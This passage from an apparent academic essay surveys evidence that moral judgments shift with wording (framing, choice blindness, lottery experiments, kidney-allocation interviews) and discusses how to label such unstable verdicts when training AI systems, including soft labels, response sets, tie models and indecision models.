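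Changing the task had a much larger effect. When people chose which act was more right, they picked direct killing to save 100 in 60 percent of the pairs. Others did a *matching* task, filling in a missing number of lives to make the two acts equally right, and their answers implied a preference for direct killing in 92 percent of the pairs. In a comparison of rating with matching, the figures were 53 and 93 percent. When 134 undergraduates did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, Landy and colleagues found 86 percent for matching and 53 percent for choice or rating. Ordinary wavering over two weeks shouldn't move the average that far in one direction.

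In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025), Lemli and Landy found a similar pattern across three studies with 500 people. Participants compared a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life, and put more weight on effectiveness in matching tasks than in choice or rating tasks.

Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot. The results do show that the task affects how much weight people give to numbers. People asked for a number of lives pay more attention to lives, just as people asked for a price pay more attention to winnings. But a matching task also assumes that some number would make the two acts equally right. A person who thinks that stabbing an innocent man is wrong however many people it saves has no good way to fill in the blank, and the figure she writes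 may be poor evidence of her view. Some of the reversals could therefore come from people with firm convictions answering a question that doesn't fit their views.

People can also become more principled when they see cases together. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2016) presented the standard trolley case and the footbridge case at the same time. People's usual verdicts on these cases fit a distinction between intended harm and side effects. Those who judged the cases together tended to drop that distinction and either approve of both acts or reject both. Their reasoning could have improved, or they could have felt the same urge to make answers fit together that makes arbitrary prices look orderly.

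In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether people notice when their recorded moral opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a clipboard. When participants turned the page, a hidden strip of paper came off it and stuck to the back of the board, exposing reworded versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should permit it. The researchers then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

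Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

The study is good evidence that people can give sincere-sounding reasons for a moral view they didn't express a few minutes earlier, so a fluent justification doesn't prove that the person has a settled view. The study is weaker evidence that people had no view to begin with. Participants had little reason to suspect a trick, and some may have assumed that they had misread the sentence the first time, or felt awkward about contradicting their own handwriting. If people know the arguments on both sides, as Zaller and Feldman suppose, they could also defend either answer.

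In a follow-up, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people who accepted a reversed answer about a political issue moved toward it afterward, and that some of this shift remained a week later. So a view that stays the same after the first question might have come from that question.

### The search for a purified preference

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden used this kind of evidence to criticize much of behavioral economics. *Purification* is their name for trying to remove the effects of bias from people's choices and recover what they really prefer. They argue that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no one has explained where the inner agent's preferences are supposed to come from.

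They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and a version of him with unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, whom they call SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner might still be influenced by the display, because if cake simply looks more appealing to Joe when it is close, he hasn't made a mistake in logic or missed a fact. Similarly, a perfectly informed and attentive reader of the promise case might still feel more for the daughter when the story begins with her.

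The economist Douglas Bernheim defends a version of the project that avoids much of this criticism. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), he accepts that people may construct their judgments when they choose, and says his method doesn't need an inner agent. Under this method, an analyst discards choices made by people who misunderstood their options and respects the rest. If the remaining choices conflict, the analyst leaves those options unranked.

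Suppose some readers of wording B think the father is still alive and will find out about the sale. The analyst can discard their answers because they misunderstood the story, without any theory of what they really want. That seems a sensible reply to Infante and colleagues. But the woman understood both wordings, so the analyst has no grounds to discard either of her answers, and Bernheim's method gives no ranking in the case where a trainer needs one. In practice, his position on such cases is hard to distinguish from the imprecision reading.

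Other defenders of constructed preference no longer try to recover an existing preference. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), argue that people who design surveys about wetlands or clean air should work as architects rather than archaeologists, helping respondents build a defensible value one part at a time. Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If a doctor's description of the options helps create the patient's preference, respecting the patient's choice is no longer enough to make consent meaningful, and the doctor has to help the patient decide without taking over. Slovic accepts that quite different justifications might be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. Two careful survey designers could therefore help the same person reach different verdicts without either designer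 making an error.

### When a frame supplies a reason

All of this assumes that a person who values the same thing differently under two descriptions has made a mistake, or at least hasn't made up her mind. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues instead, in *Frame It Again* (2020), that different frames can bring out different reasons, all of them real, and that it can be rational to respond to each.

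Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*, and thinks that Agamemnon would understand his situation less well if he settled on one description of the act and forgot the other.

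The obvious objection is that these preferences are circular. Suppose Agamemnon plans to kill Iphigenia. When he thinks of this as murder, he would give up a gold coin to fail the fleet instead. If he then thought of Artemis's will, he would give up another coin to return to his first plan. He would have paid two coins to end up where he started. Economists call this a *money pump*, and many regard it as proof that cyclical preferences are irrational.

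Bermúdez can answer that the trades work only on someone who considers only one description at each step, and that his Agamemnon keeps both in mind. But then it is unclear in what sense Agamemnon still prefers the act under one description and not under the other. He has strong reasons both for and against a single act. Either he can weigh those reasons and reach an overall preference, or he can't, and his preferences are incomplete.

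Bermúdez argues persuasively that people who change their evaluation with the frame aren't necessarily making a mistake. His argument applies best to descriptions that name different reasons, as "murder" and "Artemis's will" do. The two wordings of the promise case both mention the operation and the promise, and differ only in which comes first. Putting a reason first may help a reader notice it, but doesn't make it stronger.

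## Telling the three readings apart

The woman in the promise case says "permissible" 90 percent of the time when the story opens with the operation and 20 percent of the time when it opens with the promise. All three readings can explain those figures. More answers to the same two questions would only make the figures more precise, so a researcher has to ask her something different to tell the readings apart.

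### Six tests

The table lists six tests and what each reading predicts for them. It uses the strong form of the construction reading, in which she has no values that limit her answer, because milder forms make nearly the same predictions as the imprecision reading.

| Test | Error reading | Imprecision reading | Construction reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same wording | Answers vary around a fixed rate | Answers vary around a fixed rate | Later answers drift toward her first one |
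| Show both wordings side by side and ask for one answer | She settles on one verdict and keeps to it | She sees the conflict but feels no pull toward either verdict | Her answer depends on the layout of the page |
| Offer "I cannot decide" or a coin flip, then attach a small cost | She uses it only in near-ties, and otherwise pays to choose | She uses it across a range of cases, and won't pay to choose | Her use of it depends on how the question presents it |
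| Improve one option slightly, then greatly | A slight improvement shifts her answers a little, and a great one settles them | A slight improvement leaves the case open, and a great one settles it | Neither reliably settles it |
| Time the answers | Slowest when the options are nearly equal | Slow throughout the open range | Slow if she has to work out an answer, quick if the wording supplies one |
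| Ask again after giving reasons on both sides | Both wordings now lead to the same verdict | Wording matters less, but the case stays open | She settles on whichever side the discussion happened to favor |

A single answer to the side-by-side version is weak evidence of a definite view, because almost anyone can produce one when asked. The researcher should repeat the question a week later with the two wordings swapped, then ask the separate versions again. If the respondent had a definite view that one wording obscured, she should now give the same verdict every time and regard some of her earlier answers as mistakes. The people Kahneman described as "dumbfounded" by their conflicting answers to the disease problem fit the imprecise-values reading better.

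The coin-flip test can include a fee, either for flipping the coin or for choosing. If flipping costs money, people who press the button to save effort will stop, but so will people who really can't decide, since they can flip a coin in their heads for free. Charging for the choice works better, because people with a clear preference will pay a few cents to get what they want, while people without one have no reason to pay.

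Moral cases complicate this. A person who thinks it wrong to leave a life to chance may pay to choose even if she has no idea what to choose. Another may have a view but still prefer a coin flip, to avoid feeling responsible. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes an interview participant who liked the idea of a computer allocating kidneys because a person could then follow its answer without regret or guilt.

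The improvement test applies the small-improvement argument to one person's answers. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, describe a version that uses how often people choose each option. Suppose someone chooses to sell the house half the time and to keep it half the time. If she still splits evenly when the operation is slightly more likely to succeed, but always takes the better operation when she compares the two operations directly, she isn't indifferent between selling and keeping the house.

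Passing a test like this doesn't prove much by itself. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that a person who picks one of two options 99 percent of the time can pass their formal test for indifference, although she is more naturally described as preferring that option and occasionally choosing the other by mistake. The improvement test is also weak at separating error from imprecision. If wording strongly biases her answers, a great improvement in the operation will overcome the bias but a slight one won't, and we would expect the same pattern if she had a range of weightings.

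### The promise case under test

Here is how a researcher might combine the results. Suppose the researcher starts by giving each reading a one-in-three chance. After each test, the odds change according to how probable the result would be on each reading:

new odds = old odds × relative probability of the result

All the results and relative probabilities below are invented. The last two columns list the error, imprecision and construction readings in that order.

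| Invented result | Relative probability | Balance afterward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| *Same wording:* her answers stay near 90 and 20 percent "permissible", with no drift toward her first answer | 2 : 2 : 1 | 40 / 40 / 20 |
| *Side by side:* she says "permissible" three times out of six and calls none of her earlier answers a mistake | 1 : 3 : 2 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| *Coin flip:* she takes it 7 times out of 10 when everything is free, and 6 times out of 10 when choosing costs 10 cents | 1 : 2 : 1 | 12.5 / 75 / 12.5 |
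| *Improvement:* raising the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent changes little, but at 80 percent she says "permissible" in both wordings | 2 : 2 : 1 | 13 / 80 / 7 |
| *Timing:* she takes 14 seconds on this case and 8 on easy ones | 1 : 1 : 1 | 13 / 80 / 7 |
| *Reasons on both sides:* she now says "permissible" 75 percent of the time in one wording and 65 percent in the other | 2 : 1 : 2 | 22 / 67 / 11 |

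The side-by-side test helps most in telling the readings apart. Timing doesn't help, because all three can explain a slow answer to a hard question. The last result goes against the trend. After hearing both sides, she leans toward "permissible" in both wordings, so the remaining difference between them has disappeared. The reasons may have helped her find a view she already had, as the error reading implies, or form one, as the construction reading implies. The imprecision reading can explain the change if reflection narrowed her range of weightings, but the change was less expected on that reading.

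The final 67 percent depends heavily on the starting probabilities. The six tests together favor imprecision over error by three to one, but a researcher who began 80 percent confident in the error reading, with 10 percent on each of the others, would still finish at about 70 percent for error and 26 percent for imprecision.

The calculation also treats each result as independent evidence. If the woman dislikes committing herself, that would explain both her wavering in the side-by-side test and her use of the coin, and the table would count the same trait twice. Without the coin-flip result, the final balance is 33 / 50 / 17.

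Researchers could replace some of the invented probabilities with measured ones. They could pay participants according to a known formula, so that one option is definitely worth more, and then describe the options in misleading ways. Giving these participants the six tests would show how people with definite values but biased answers respond. A comparison group for the imprecision reading would be harder to build, because the researchers would have to know beforehand that the participants' values were imprecise.

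### What experiments with lotteries have found

Economists have tried to separate some of the causes of variable answers. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2015), people faced some questions several times in a row and knew that the questions would repeat. According to a later review, 71 percent still gave different answers, compared with 90 percent when the repeats were far apart. Forgetting can't explain why someone changes her answer to a question she has just answered, so Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that many people vary their answers on purpose.

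People may deliberately randomize their choices outside the laboratory too. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) describes work by Dwenger and colleagues, who found signs of this in a German clearinghouse for university admissions, where applicants must submit several rankings of universities.

The main rival explanation is weak preference. People may vary their answers because they care little which option they get. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) contrast this explanation with deliberate randomization. If people do randomize on purpose, they might do so because they like a mixture of two options better than either one, which is a definite preference, or because they can't decide.

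Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, separated these possibilities by showing people their own mixtures. The experiment had 900 participants, recruited online, in three groups of 300. In the main version, participants used a slider to combine two lotteries in steps of 10 percent. Later they could combine that mixture with one of the original lotteries.

Suppose someone makes a mixture of 70 percent lottery A and 30 percent lottery B, and is later asked to divide the weight between that mixture and A. If she made the mixture because she likes it best, she should put all the weight on it. If the 70 percent only reflects a leaning toward A, she should put most of the weight on A. If she didn't know which lottery she preferred, she could skip both questions and accept a lottery that the experimenter had chosen but not revealed.

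About half of the answers in the main version put all the weight on one lottery. Among the remaining answers from people who also answered the later question, 14.8 percent fitted a strict preference for mixtures, less than the 18.2 percent that random answers would produce. The figure was 11.4 percent in a version where people made ten separate choices instead of using a slider. It rose to 23.7 percent when Adeney told participants that they would see their own mixtures again, so some people in the main version may not have recognized theirs.

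By contrast, 75.7 percent of these answers in the main version fitted a noisy leaning toward one lottery, but random answers would fit 60 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the simulation method. The result is therefore good evidence against a widespread taste for mixtures but only moderate evidence for noisy leanings.

It is also poor evidence for the error reading over the imprecision reading. Adeney's "stochastic choice" category includes random-preference models, and a person with a range of admissible weightings could behave just as those models predict. Adeney suggests giving people whichever option they choose most often, but in the promise case the most common answer depends on the wording.

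In the main version of this experiment, about 44 percent of people skipped at least one of the first set of questions, but participants skipped only 8.7 percent of those questions overall. Those who skipped a question still answered the related one 76 percent of the time. Adeney thinks these figures understate uncertainty, because people tend to prefer answering to skipping, and some will dislike an undisclosed substitute.

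In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave 175 students in China a series of choices between a bet and either a sure sum or another lottery. Students could express indecision by letting a computer pick at random for free, or pay ¥0.10 to pick an option themselves. One bet offered a 25 percent chance of ¥80.

A student who definitely values the long shot at ¥18 would lose ¥1 on average by taking the random pick between it and a sure ¥16, since half the time she would get something worth ¥2 less to her. She should gladly pay ¥0.10 to avoid that. Yet 78 percent of students took the random pick at least once, and for the long shot, the range of sure sums over which they did so averaged ¥4.74. Students with wider ranges also tended to report more doubt about their choices. Most of them evidently did not know exactly what the bet was worth to them,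 although they could still have had an exact value that they couldn't identify.

A simple version of the imprecision reading does not easily explain another result from the same experiment. Each student also chose directly between the long shot and a safer bet nine times. On the imprecision reading, a student whose range for one bet lay entirely above her range for the other should have chosen the higher one every time. But 60 of the 119 students whose ranges did not overlap varied their choices, as did 28 of the 56 whose ranges overlapped. Both are about half, so whether a student's ranges overlapped did not help predict whether her choices would vary.

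Shi and colleagues conclude that how much people's answers vary depends on the type of question. The construction reading predicts this, but so does an imprecision reading in which pricing a bet and choosing between bets bring out different weightings. Either way, a coin-flip test in one format may not reveal much about a person's answers in another.

*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) also found that people kept varying their choices when questions were repeated, and that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained this. Their choices varied more when prominent features of the lotteries conflicted, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. This suggests a real conflict between considerations, which is closer to a moral dilemma than random slips are.

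All of these experiments used lotteries, so it is uncertain how far their results carry over to moral cases. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, cite kidney-allocation experiments in which participants often reported indecision when they had the option, so indecision may be more common in moral cases than Adeney's skipped questions suggest. The low figure for mixtures may not carry over either, because someone may think that fairness requires giving two kidney patients equal chances, and so choose a coin flip as the right answer rather than as a way to avoid answering. Flanigan and Si describe a related problem in which a person wants kidneys to go to parents and childless patients in fair proportions, so her preference in one case depends on what happens in the others. If she alternates between the two groups, her answers may look inconsistent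 case by case although she is following a definite policy.

### Evidence closer to moral judgment

In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman ran a test similar to the last one in the table, using problems that included a version of the disease problem. Some participants saw an opposing frame as well as the original one, and others discussed the problem with people who had started from a different frame. Framing effects shrank sharply in both conditions.

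This shows that framing effects seen in people who read only one version may not persist after ordinary debate. It doesn't show that debate uncovers settled views, because two groups can give the same average answer while everyone in them is still wavering. To find out whether their views are settled, a researcher would have to question the same people again later, using both wordings.

The kidney interviews examined individuals more closely, but with less control. Keswani and colleagues asked 20 members of the American public to choose between patients and explain their reasoning. Each participant judged three pairs. The researchers built the first pair around features the participant had called relevant. They took the other two from an earlier kidney study because participants in that study had often changed their answers to those pairs.

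The researchers counted 6 of the 20 participants as expressing uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and 4 as changing a stated opinion during the interview. After choosing a patient who would gain 10 years over one who would gain 20, one participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Flanigan and Si coded the same transcripts by hand and with a language model, and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 participants. They looked for five markers: statements that the choice was hard, self-correction, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort with having to choose. Hedging included phrases such as "I think maybe" and "I guess", which many people use even when they are sure. Eight participants showed at least one marker on two or more of the three pairs, which is probably a better indication of how many were struggling. Since the researchers picked two of the pairs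 for their difficulty, neither figure applies to moral judgment in general.

The transcripts contain some evidence for each reading:

- Many participants said that they had been weighing the patients' features against each other, but they could give only rough weights and not exact ones. A range of weightings would produce this, although people may also use exact weights without being able to report them.
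- Four participants wanted more information about the patients. Their hesitation may have come from missing facts, and they might have had a firm view once they knew them.
- One participant had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, and then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. This could be a new preference forming during the interview, or the participant could have noticed how an old one applied.

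None of these participants took the six tests, so the interviews can suggest explanations but can't choose between them.

### Where the tests run out

More than one reading can be true of the same person. Suppose the woman's values allow her to give the operation any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remaining weight on the promise, but a vivid wording pushes her to 0.7. If the benefit of the operation is 0.6 and the badness of breaking the promise is 1, her values rule out selling, because even the highest weight they allow gives 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.04. At a weight of 0.7 the balance is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, and she calls the sale permissible. Her values are imprecise, and she also makes an error. A researcher could look for such errors by gradually reducing the operation's benefit and checking whether she still answers "permissible" to the vivid wording when her values rule out the sale.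 The researcher would need to estimate her range from some other source, and the results from Shi and colleagues suggest that a range measured with one type of question may not apply to another.

Some tests may also create the preference they are supposed to detect. In the kidney interviews, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Giving the woman reasons on both sides is a much stronger influence, and she may repeat the verdict she settles on in every later test. The researcher should therefore leave that test until last.

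Varying the order of the reasons would help too. If people who hear the father's side first mostly end up against the sale, and people who hear the daughter's side first mostly end up in favor, the discussion is probably shaping their verdicts. This comparison needs two groups, because each person can hear the arguments for the first time only once. Nobody can observe what the woman would have concluded if she had heard them in the other order.

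Some disagreements between the readings would remain even with perfect records of a person's choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid state conditions for the choices of someone whose incomplete preferences leave the options she chooses among unranked. They prove that a standard error model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise, also meets these conditions. The conditions depend only on which options she ever chooses, so data on how often she chooses each one can rule out some versions of either account. But frequencies can't separate random preference from a range of admissible weightings. The researcher can ask her which answers she stands by, but if she says "both", a defender of the error reading can still reply that she doesn't know what she prefers.

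## Choosing labels for cases without a stable verdict

Even if a researcher becomes fairly confident about why the woman's verdict on the promise case changes with the wording, someone training an AI system on her answers still has to decide what to record as the correct output for that case.

### Six labels for one case

The table shows the main options. A *soft label* is a training target that assigns a probability to each verdict instead of marking one as correct.

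| Label | What it records for the promise case | When it makes sense | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | "Permissible" | Error reading, if the biases of the two wordings cancel out | The label changes when the mix of wordings changes |
| Soft | 55% "permissible" | Error reading, if her answers vary at random | The system predicts 55% in both wordings, and her answers match it in neither |
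| One per frame | 90% in wording A, 20% in wording B | Construction reading, if the aim is only to predict what she will say | Users get the verdict they want by rewording the question |
| Set of acceptable verdicts | Both "permissible" and "wrong" | Imprecision reading | She sees both wordings and calls one of her verdicts a mistake |
| "Undecided" | "Undecided" | Imprecision reading, if she says so herself | She would pay to choose |
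| None (drop the case) | Nothing | Construction reading, or a question she misunderstood | The system gives confident verdicts on similar cases |

The right label depends as much on the system's purpose as on why the judgments change. A political pollster who wants to predict how people will respond to a question needs one label per frame, whatever explains the responses. A system that gives advice shouldn't copy those labels, or its advice will change with the wording too.

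If a verdict is unstable because the person's values are imprecise, the case can be labeled with a set of acceptable verdicts or with "undecided". Training on the set lets the system answer either "permissible" or "wrong" without penalty, while training on "undecided" treats both answers as errors. Neither label fits a woman who thinks selling the house and keeping it are both fine, because she has a settled view that the sale is permissible.

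### What pooling loses

Trainers usually fit a system to soft labels by minimizing *cross-entropy*, a penalty that grows as the system gives less probability to the answers people actually gave. If y is the share of answers that are "permissible" and q is the probability the system gives to "permissible", the penalty is:

loss = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

It is smallest when q equals y. Suppose a trainer pools the woman's answers to the promise case, half from each wording, and asks the system for a single prediction. The average loss is:

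½[−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)] + ½[−0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q)] = −0.55 ln q − 0.45 ln(1 − q)

In the diary case, she says "permissible" 55 percent of the time under each wording, so the loss is also −0.55 ln q − 0.45 ln(1 − q). Both cases therefore give the system the same target, 55 percent, and no amount of training on the pooled answers will teach it the difference.

The difference between the two cases reappears if the system can make a separate prediction for each wording. Its lowest possible loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.41 on the promise case but stays at 0.69 on the diary case. A trainer can use this to check quickly whether wording has an effect before deciding on a label.

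A language model's input includes the wording, so the model can learn both the 90 and the 20 percent if the trainer pairs each answer with the text that produced it. If the trainer averages the answers first, the model learns 55 percent for both texts. Averaging makes the model more consistent than the woman, which may be desirable, but leaves it with no record that her answers varied.

### Letting people accept more than one verdict

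Asking for a single answer also hides whether the respondent thought another answer was reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in people who rate AI output, for example as toxic or not. It compares a *forced choice*, where the rater picks one option, with a *response set*, where the rater picks every option that seems reasonable.

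They separate three things that a forced choice mixes together. A rater has a stable set of options that she would consistently endorse if she were careful. She may report a different set through inattention. If she has to give one answer, she then picks one option from the set. In their notation:

forced answers = F × E × stable sets

Here E contains the probabilities that a rater reports a set of options other than her stable one, and F contains the probabilities that she picks each option from the set she has in mind.

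On the imprecision reading, the woman's stable set in the promise case contains both verdicts, and the wording changes only F. She picks "permissible" 90 percent of the time under wording A and 20 percent under wording B, but one label containing both verdicts covers all her answers. On the error reading, her stable set contains a single verdict, and the wording changes E. Her forced answers are the same under both readings, so a trainer who wants to use sets as labels has to ask her for the set.

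Ignoring sets of reasonable labels can lead developers to choose a worse model. In an experiment on toxicity ratings, Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models in place of human raters. The model chosen by the usual method, agreement with single labels, performed 34 percent worse than the model chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. The figure could be quite different for moral verdicts.

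People may also tick both verdicts because they know that others disagree, even if their own view is firm. A survey should therefore ask which verdicts respondents could themselves endorse.

### Models that allow ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie, because one option always wins. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 with a parameter ν (the Greek letter nu):

chance that X beats Y = e^(value of X) / (e^(value of X) + ν × e^(value of Y))

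The chance that Y beats X has the same formula with X and Y swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If ν is 1, ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If ν is 3 and the options have equal values, each wins 25 percent of the time and they tie 50 percent of the time. If ν is still 3 but X's value is higher by 3, X wins 87 percent of the time, loses 2 percent and ties 11 percent. Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970, but *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the two models treat wins and ties similarly.

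AI researchers have begun to use these models. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a video generator on people's preferences, reports that plain Bradley-Terry often estimates a sizeable difference in value between two videos that people called tied. *TODO* (2024) found that language models trained with ties consistently outperformed models trained by direct preference optimization, a common method that uses only wins and losses. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found that leaving out ties biases estimates of preference strength, but it leaves the use of human-labeled ties to future work.

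These results are about the quality of AI output. Moral cases raise a further difficulty, because a tie model assumes that people report ties when two options are nearly equal in value. Suppose someone can't choose between two brands of envelope and also can't choose between keeping a promise to her father and paying for her daughter's operation. If the difference in value is zero for both pairs, the model gives them the same chance of a tie. It also predicts the same result for both if one option is made slightly better, although that small improvement might settle the choice of envelope and leave the moral choice unsettled.

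### What people mean by a coin flip

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested whether people say they are undecided only when the options seem equal. They described pairs of patients by age, weekly alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, and asked who should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs. Another 62 people could also answer "flip a coin". Here are the total votes for the more popular patient in each pair and for the less popular one:

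| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The more popular patient got 83 percent of the votes when people had to choose between the patients. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, that patient got 89 percent if we exclude the flips and 77 percent if we count each flip as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues found that both differences from the forced-choice group were statistically significant. The evidence is somewhat weaker than a standard test implies, because each person cast 15 votes and those votes aren't independent.

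About 71 percent of the coin flips would have to be counted for the more popular patient to match the results from the group that had to choose a patient. So if the two groups were alike, many people who asked for a coin flip were leaning toward one patient. Dropping their answers exaggerates how one-sided opinion is, and splitting them evenly understates it.

In a second study, 132 people compared 40 pairs of patients each and could ask for a coin flip. McElfresh and colleagues set aside 26 people who never did so. They then fitted several models to each of the remaining 106, including five that give different reasons for indecision:

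| When the model predicts a coin flip | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients have similar overall scores | 29 |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
| The patients have very different scores | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network was the best fit for 30 people, a standard choice model for 5, and random answering for 1. But on questions held back from the fitting, the network typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 32 percent, about the same as guessing among three answers. The similar-scores model typically gave it 43 percent and the standard choice model 41 percent, so the advantage of modeling indecision was small.

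The results suggest that people ask for a coin flip for different reasons, so a trainer can't assume that "undecided" has one meaning. They aren't evidence against the imprecision reading, even though the last model in the table wasn't the best fit for anyone. That model predicts a coin flip unless one patient is clearly better on every feature, which is much stricter than requiring one patient to be better across a limited range of weightings.

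One case from these surveys is especially hard to label. Two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They may have thought that one drink a week shouldn't determine who gets a kidney, or that a lottery was fairer, but they are very unlikely to have found the patients difficult to compare. Their verdict was "hold a lottery", which neither a majority label nor "undecided" records correctly. A system trained on the forced answers would learn to reject the heavier drinker every time.

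### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si distinguish two states that tie models treat as one. Someone deciding whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag is *indifferent*, because nothing important is at stake. Someone choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers is in *conflict*, because she has strong reasons on both sides.

Their model gives the person several priorities with different weights, and adds up the evidence for each option separately:

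strength = evidence for X + evidence for Y

lead = evidence for X − evidence for Y

The person is indifferent if the strength is below some threshold. If the strength reaches that threshold but the lead is less than a certain fraction of the strength, she is in conflict. Otherwise she prefers the option that is ahead.

In the promise case, suppose the operation and the promise each have a weight of 0.5 and the fraction is 0.2. When the two considerations are equally large, the lead is zero and she is in conflict. She prefers to sell only once the benefit of the operation is at least 1.5 times the badness of breaking the promise. A range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 gave the same threshold, so in this simple case the model's "conflict" is the same as the imprecision reading's open range.

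Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when people in either state have to choose anyway. Each decision involved five possible recipients, described by five features. The simulated person compared pairs of recipients, and an algorithm that assumed a Bradley-Terry model estimated how much weight she gave each feature. They repeated this for 40 sets of true weights.

When she was undecided, the simulated person resolved the choice in one of three ways. The losses in the table are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst choices available:

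| How she resolves a forced choice | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority that clearly favors one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the recipient most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The error in the learned weights was 14 to 24 percent of the maximum possible, so the algorithm put roughly that share of the total weight on the wrong features. The error was negligible when the person instead resolved her indecision the way the algorithm assumed. When she followed her most important priority, the algorithm gave that priority too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. When she picked people like herself, the learned weights usually shifted toward her own characteristics.

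Even so, the average losses are small, because roughly correct weights still lead to good choices in most randomly generated decisions. The worst-case figures come from the single decision in which the wrong weights cause the largest loss. Real users may bring an AI system more hard cases than random generation produces, so their average loss could be higher than the one in the table, but we can't estimate how much higher from the simulations.

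Calculating any of these losses also requires assuming that the person has exact weights. Flanigan and Si use the weighted total as a convenient measure, without claiming that she most prefers the option with the highest total. If her values really don't settle a case, there may be no loss to measure.

They then let the simulated person report indecision. With both thresholds set at 0.4, they compared what the algorithm had learned after 100 questions:

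| Treatment of indecision | Share of weight on the wrong features |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, resolved as the algorithm assumes | 8% |
| Undecided answers dropped | 17% |
| Undecided answers used | 0.7% |

With thresholds of 0.6, dropping the undecided answers raised the misplaced share to 31 percent. The dropped cases aren't a random sample, so the algorithm may never reach the right weights, no matter how many questions it uses.

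The answer "I can't decide" can be more informative than a verdict. Suppose the operation and the promise are considerations of the same size, and the algorithm has no information about how the woman weighs them, except that she is in conflict when one leads by less than a fifth of their combined strength. If we ignore noise, the answer "sell" means that her weight on the operation is at least 0.6, which rules out 60 percent of the possible weights. "I can't decide" means that it is between 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out 80 percent.

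Asking the respondent whether she was indifferent or in conflict made almost no further difference to how fast the algorithm learned. A survey could therefore offer a single "undecided" button if its only aim is to estimate weights. The distinction still helps a trainer deciding how the system should respond, because a choice between two lives calls for more care than a toss-up between two sandwiches.

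These are simulations. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, but real people might press "undecided" to save effort. The algorithm also knew which features could matter and chose the most informative question each time, a technique called *active learning*. Flanigan and Si warn that the benefit may be smaller when questions are chosen at random.

Active learning may work less well on moral judgments. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose priorities varied from one answer to the next. Active learning was more efficient than asking random questions only when this variation was small. Flanigan and Si didn't simulate changes of wording either, so a trainer would still need to check whether the woman says "undecided" in both versions of the promise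 case.

### The argument over forced answers

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing people to choose can make a rational person look irrational. Suppose the woman's values leave the promise case open. When a survey forces her to answer, she settles on a weight for the occasion, usually close to some typical weight. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an observer will then see approximately this pattern:

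chance of "sell" = Φ(typical lead of selling / (variation in her weight × size of the conflict))

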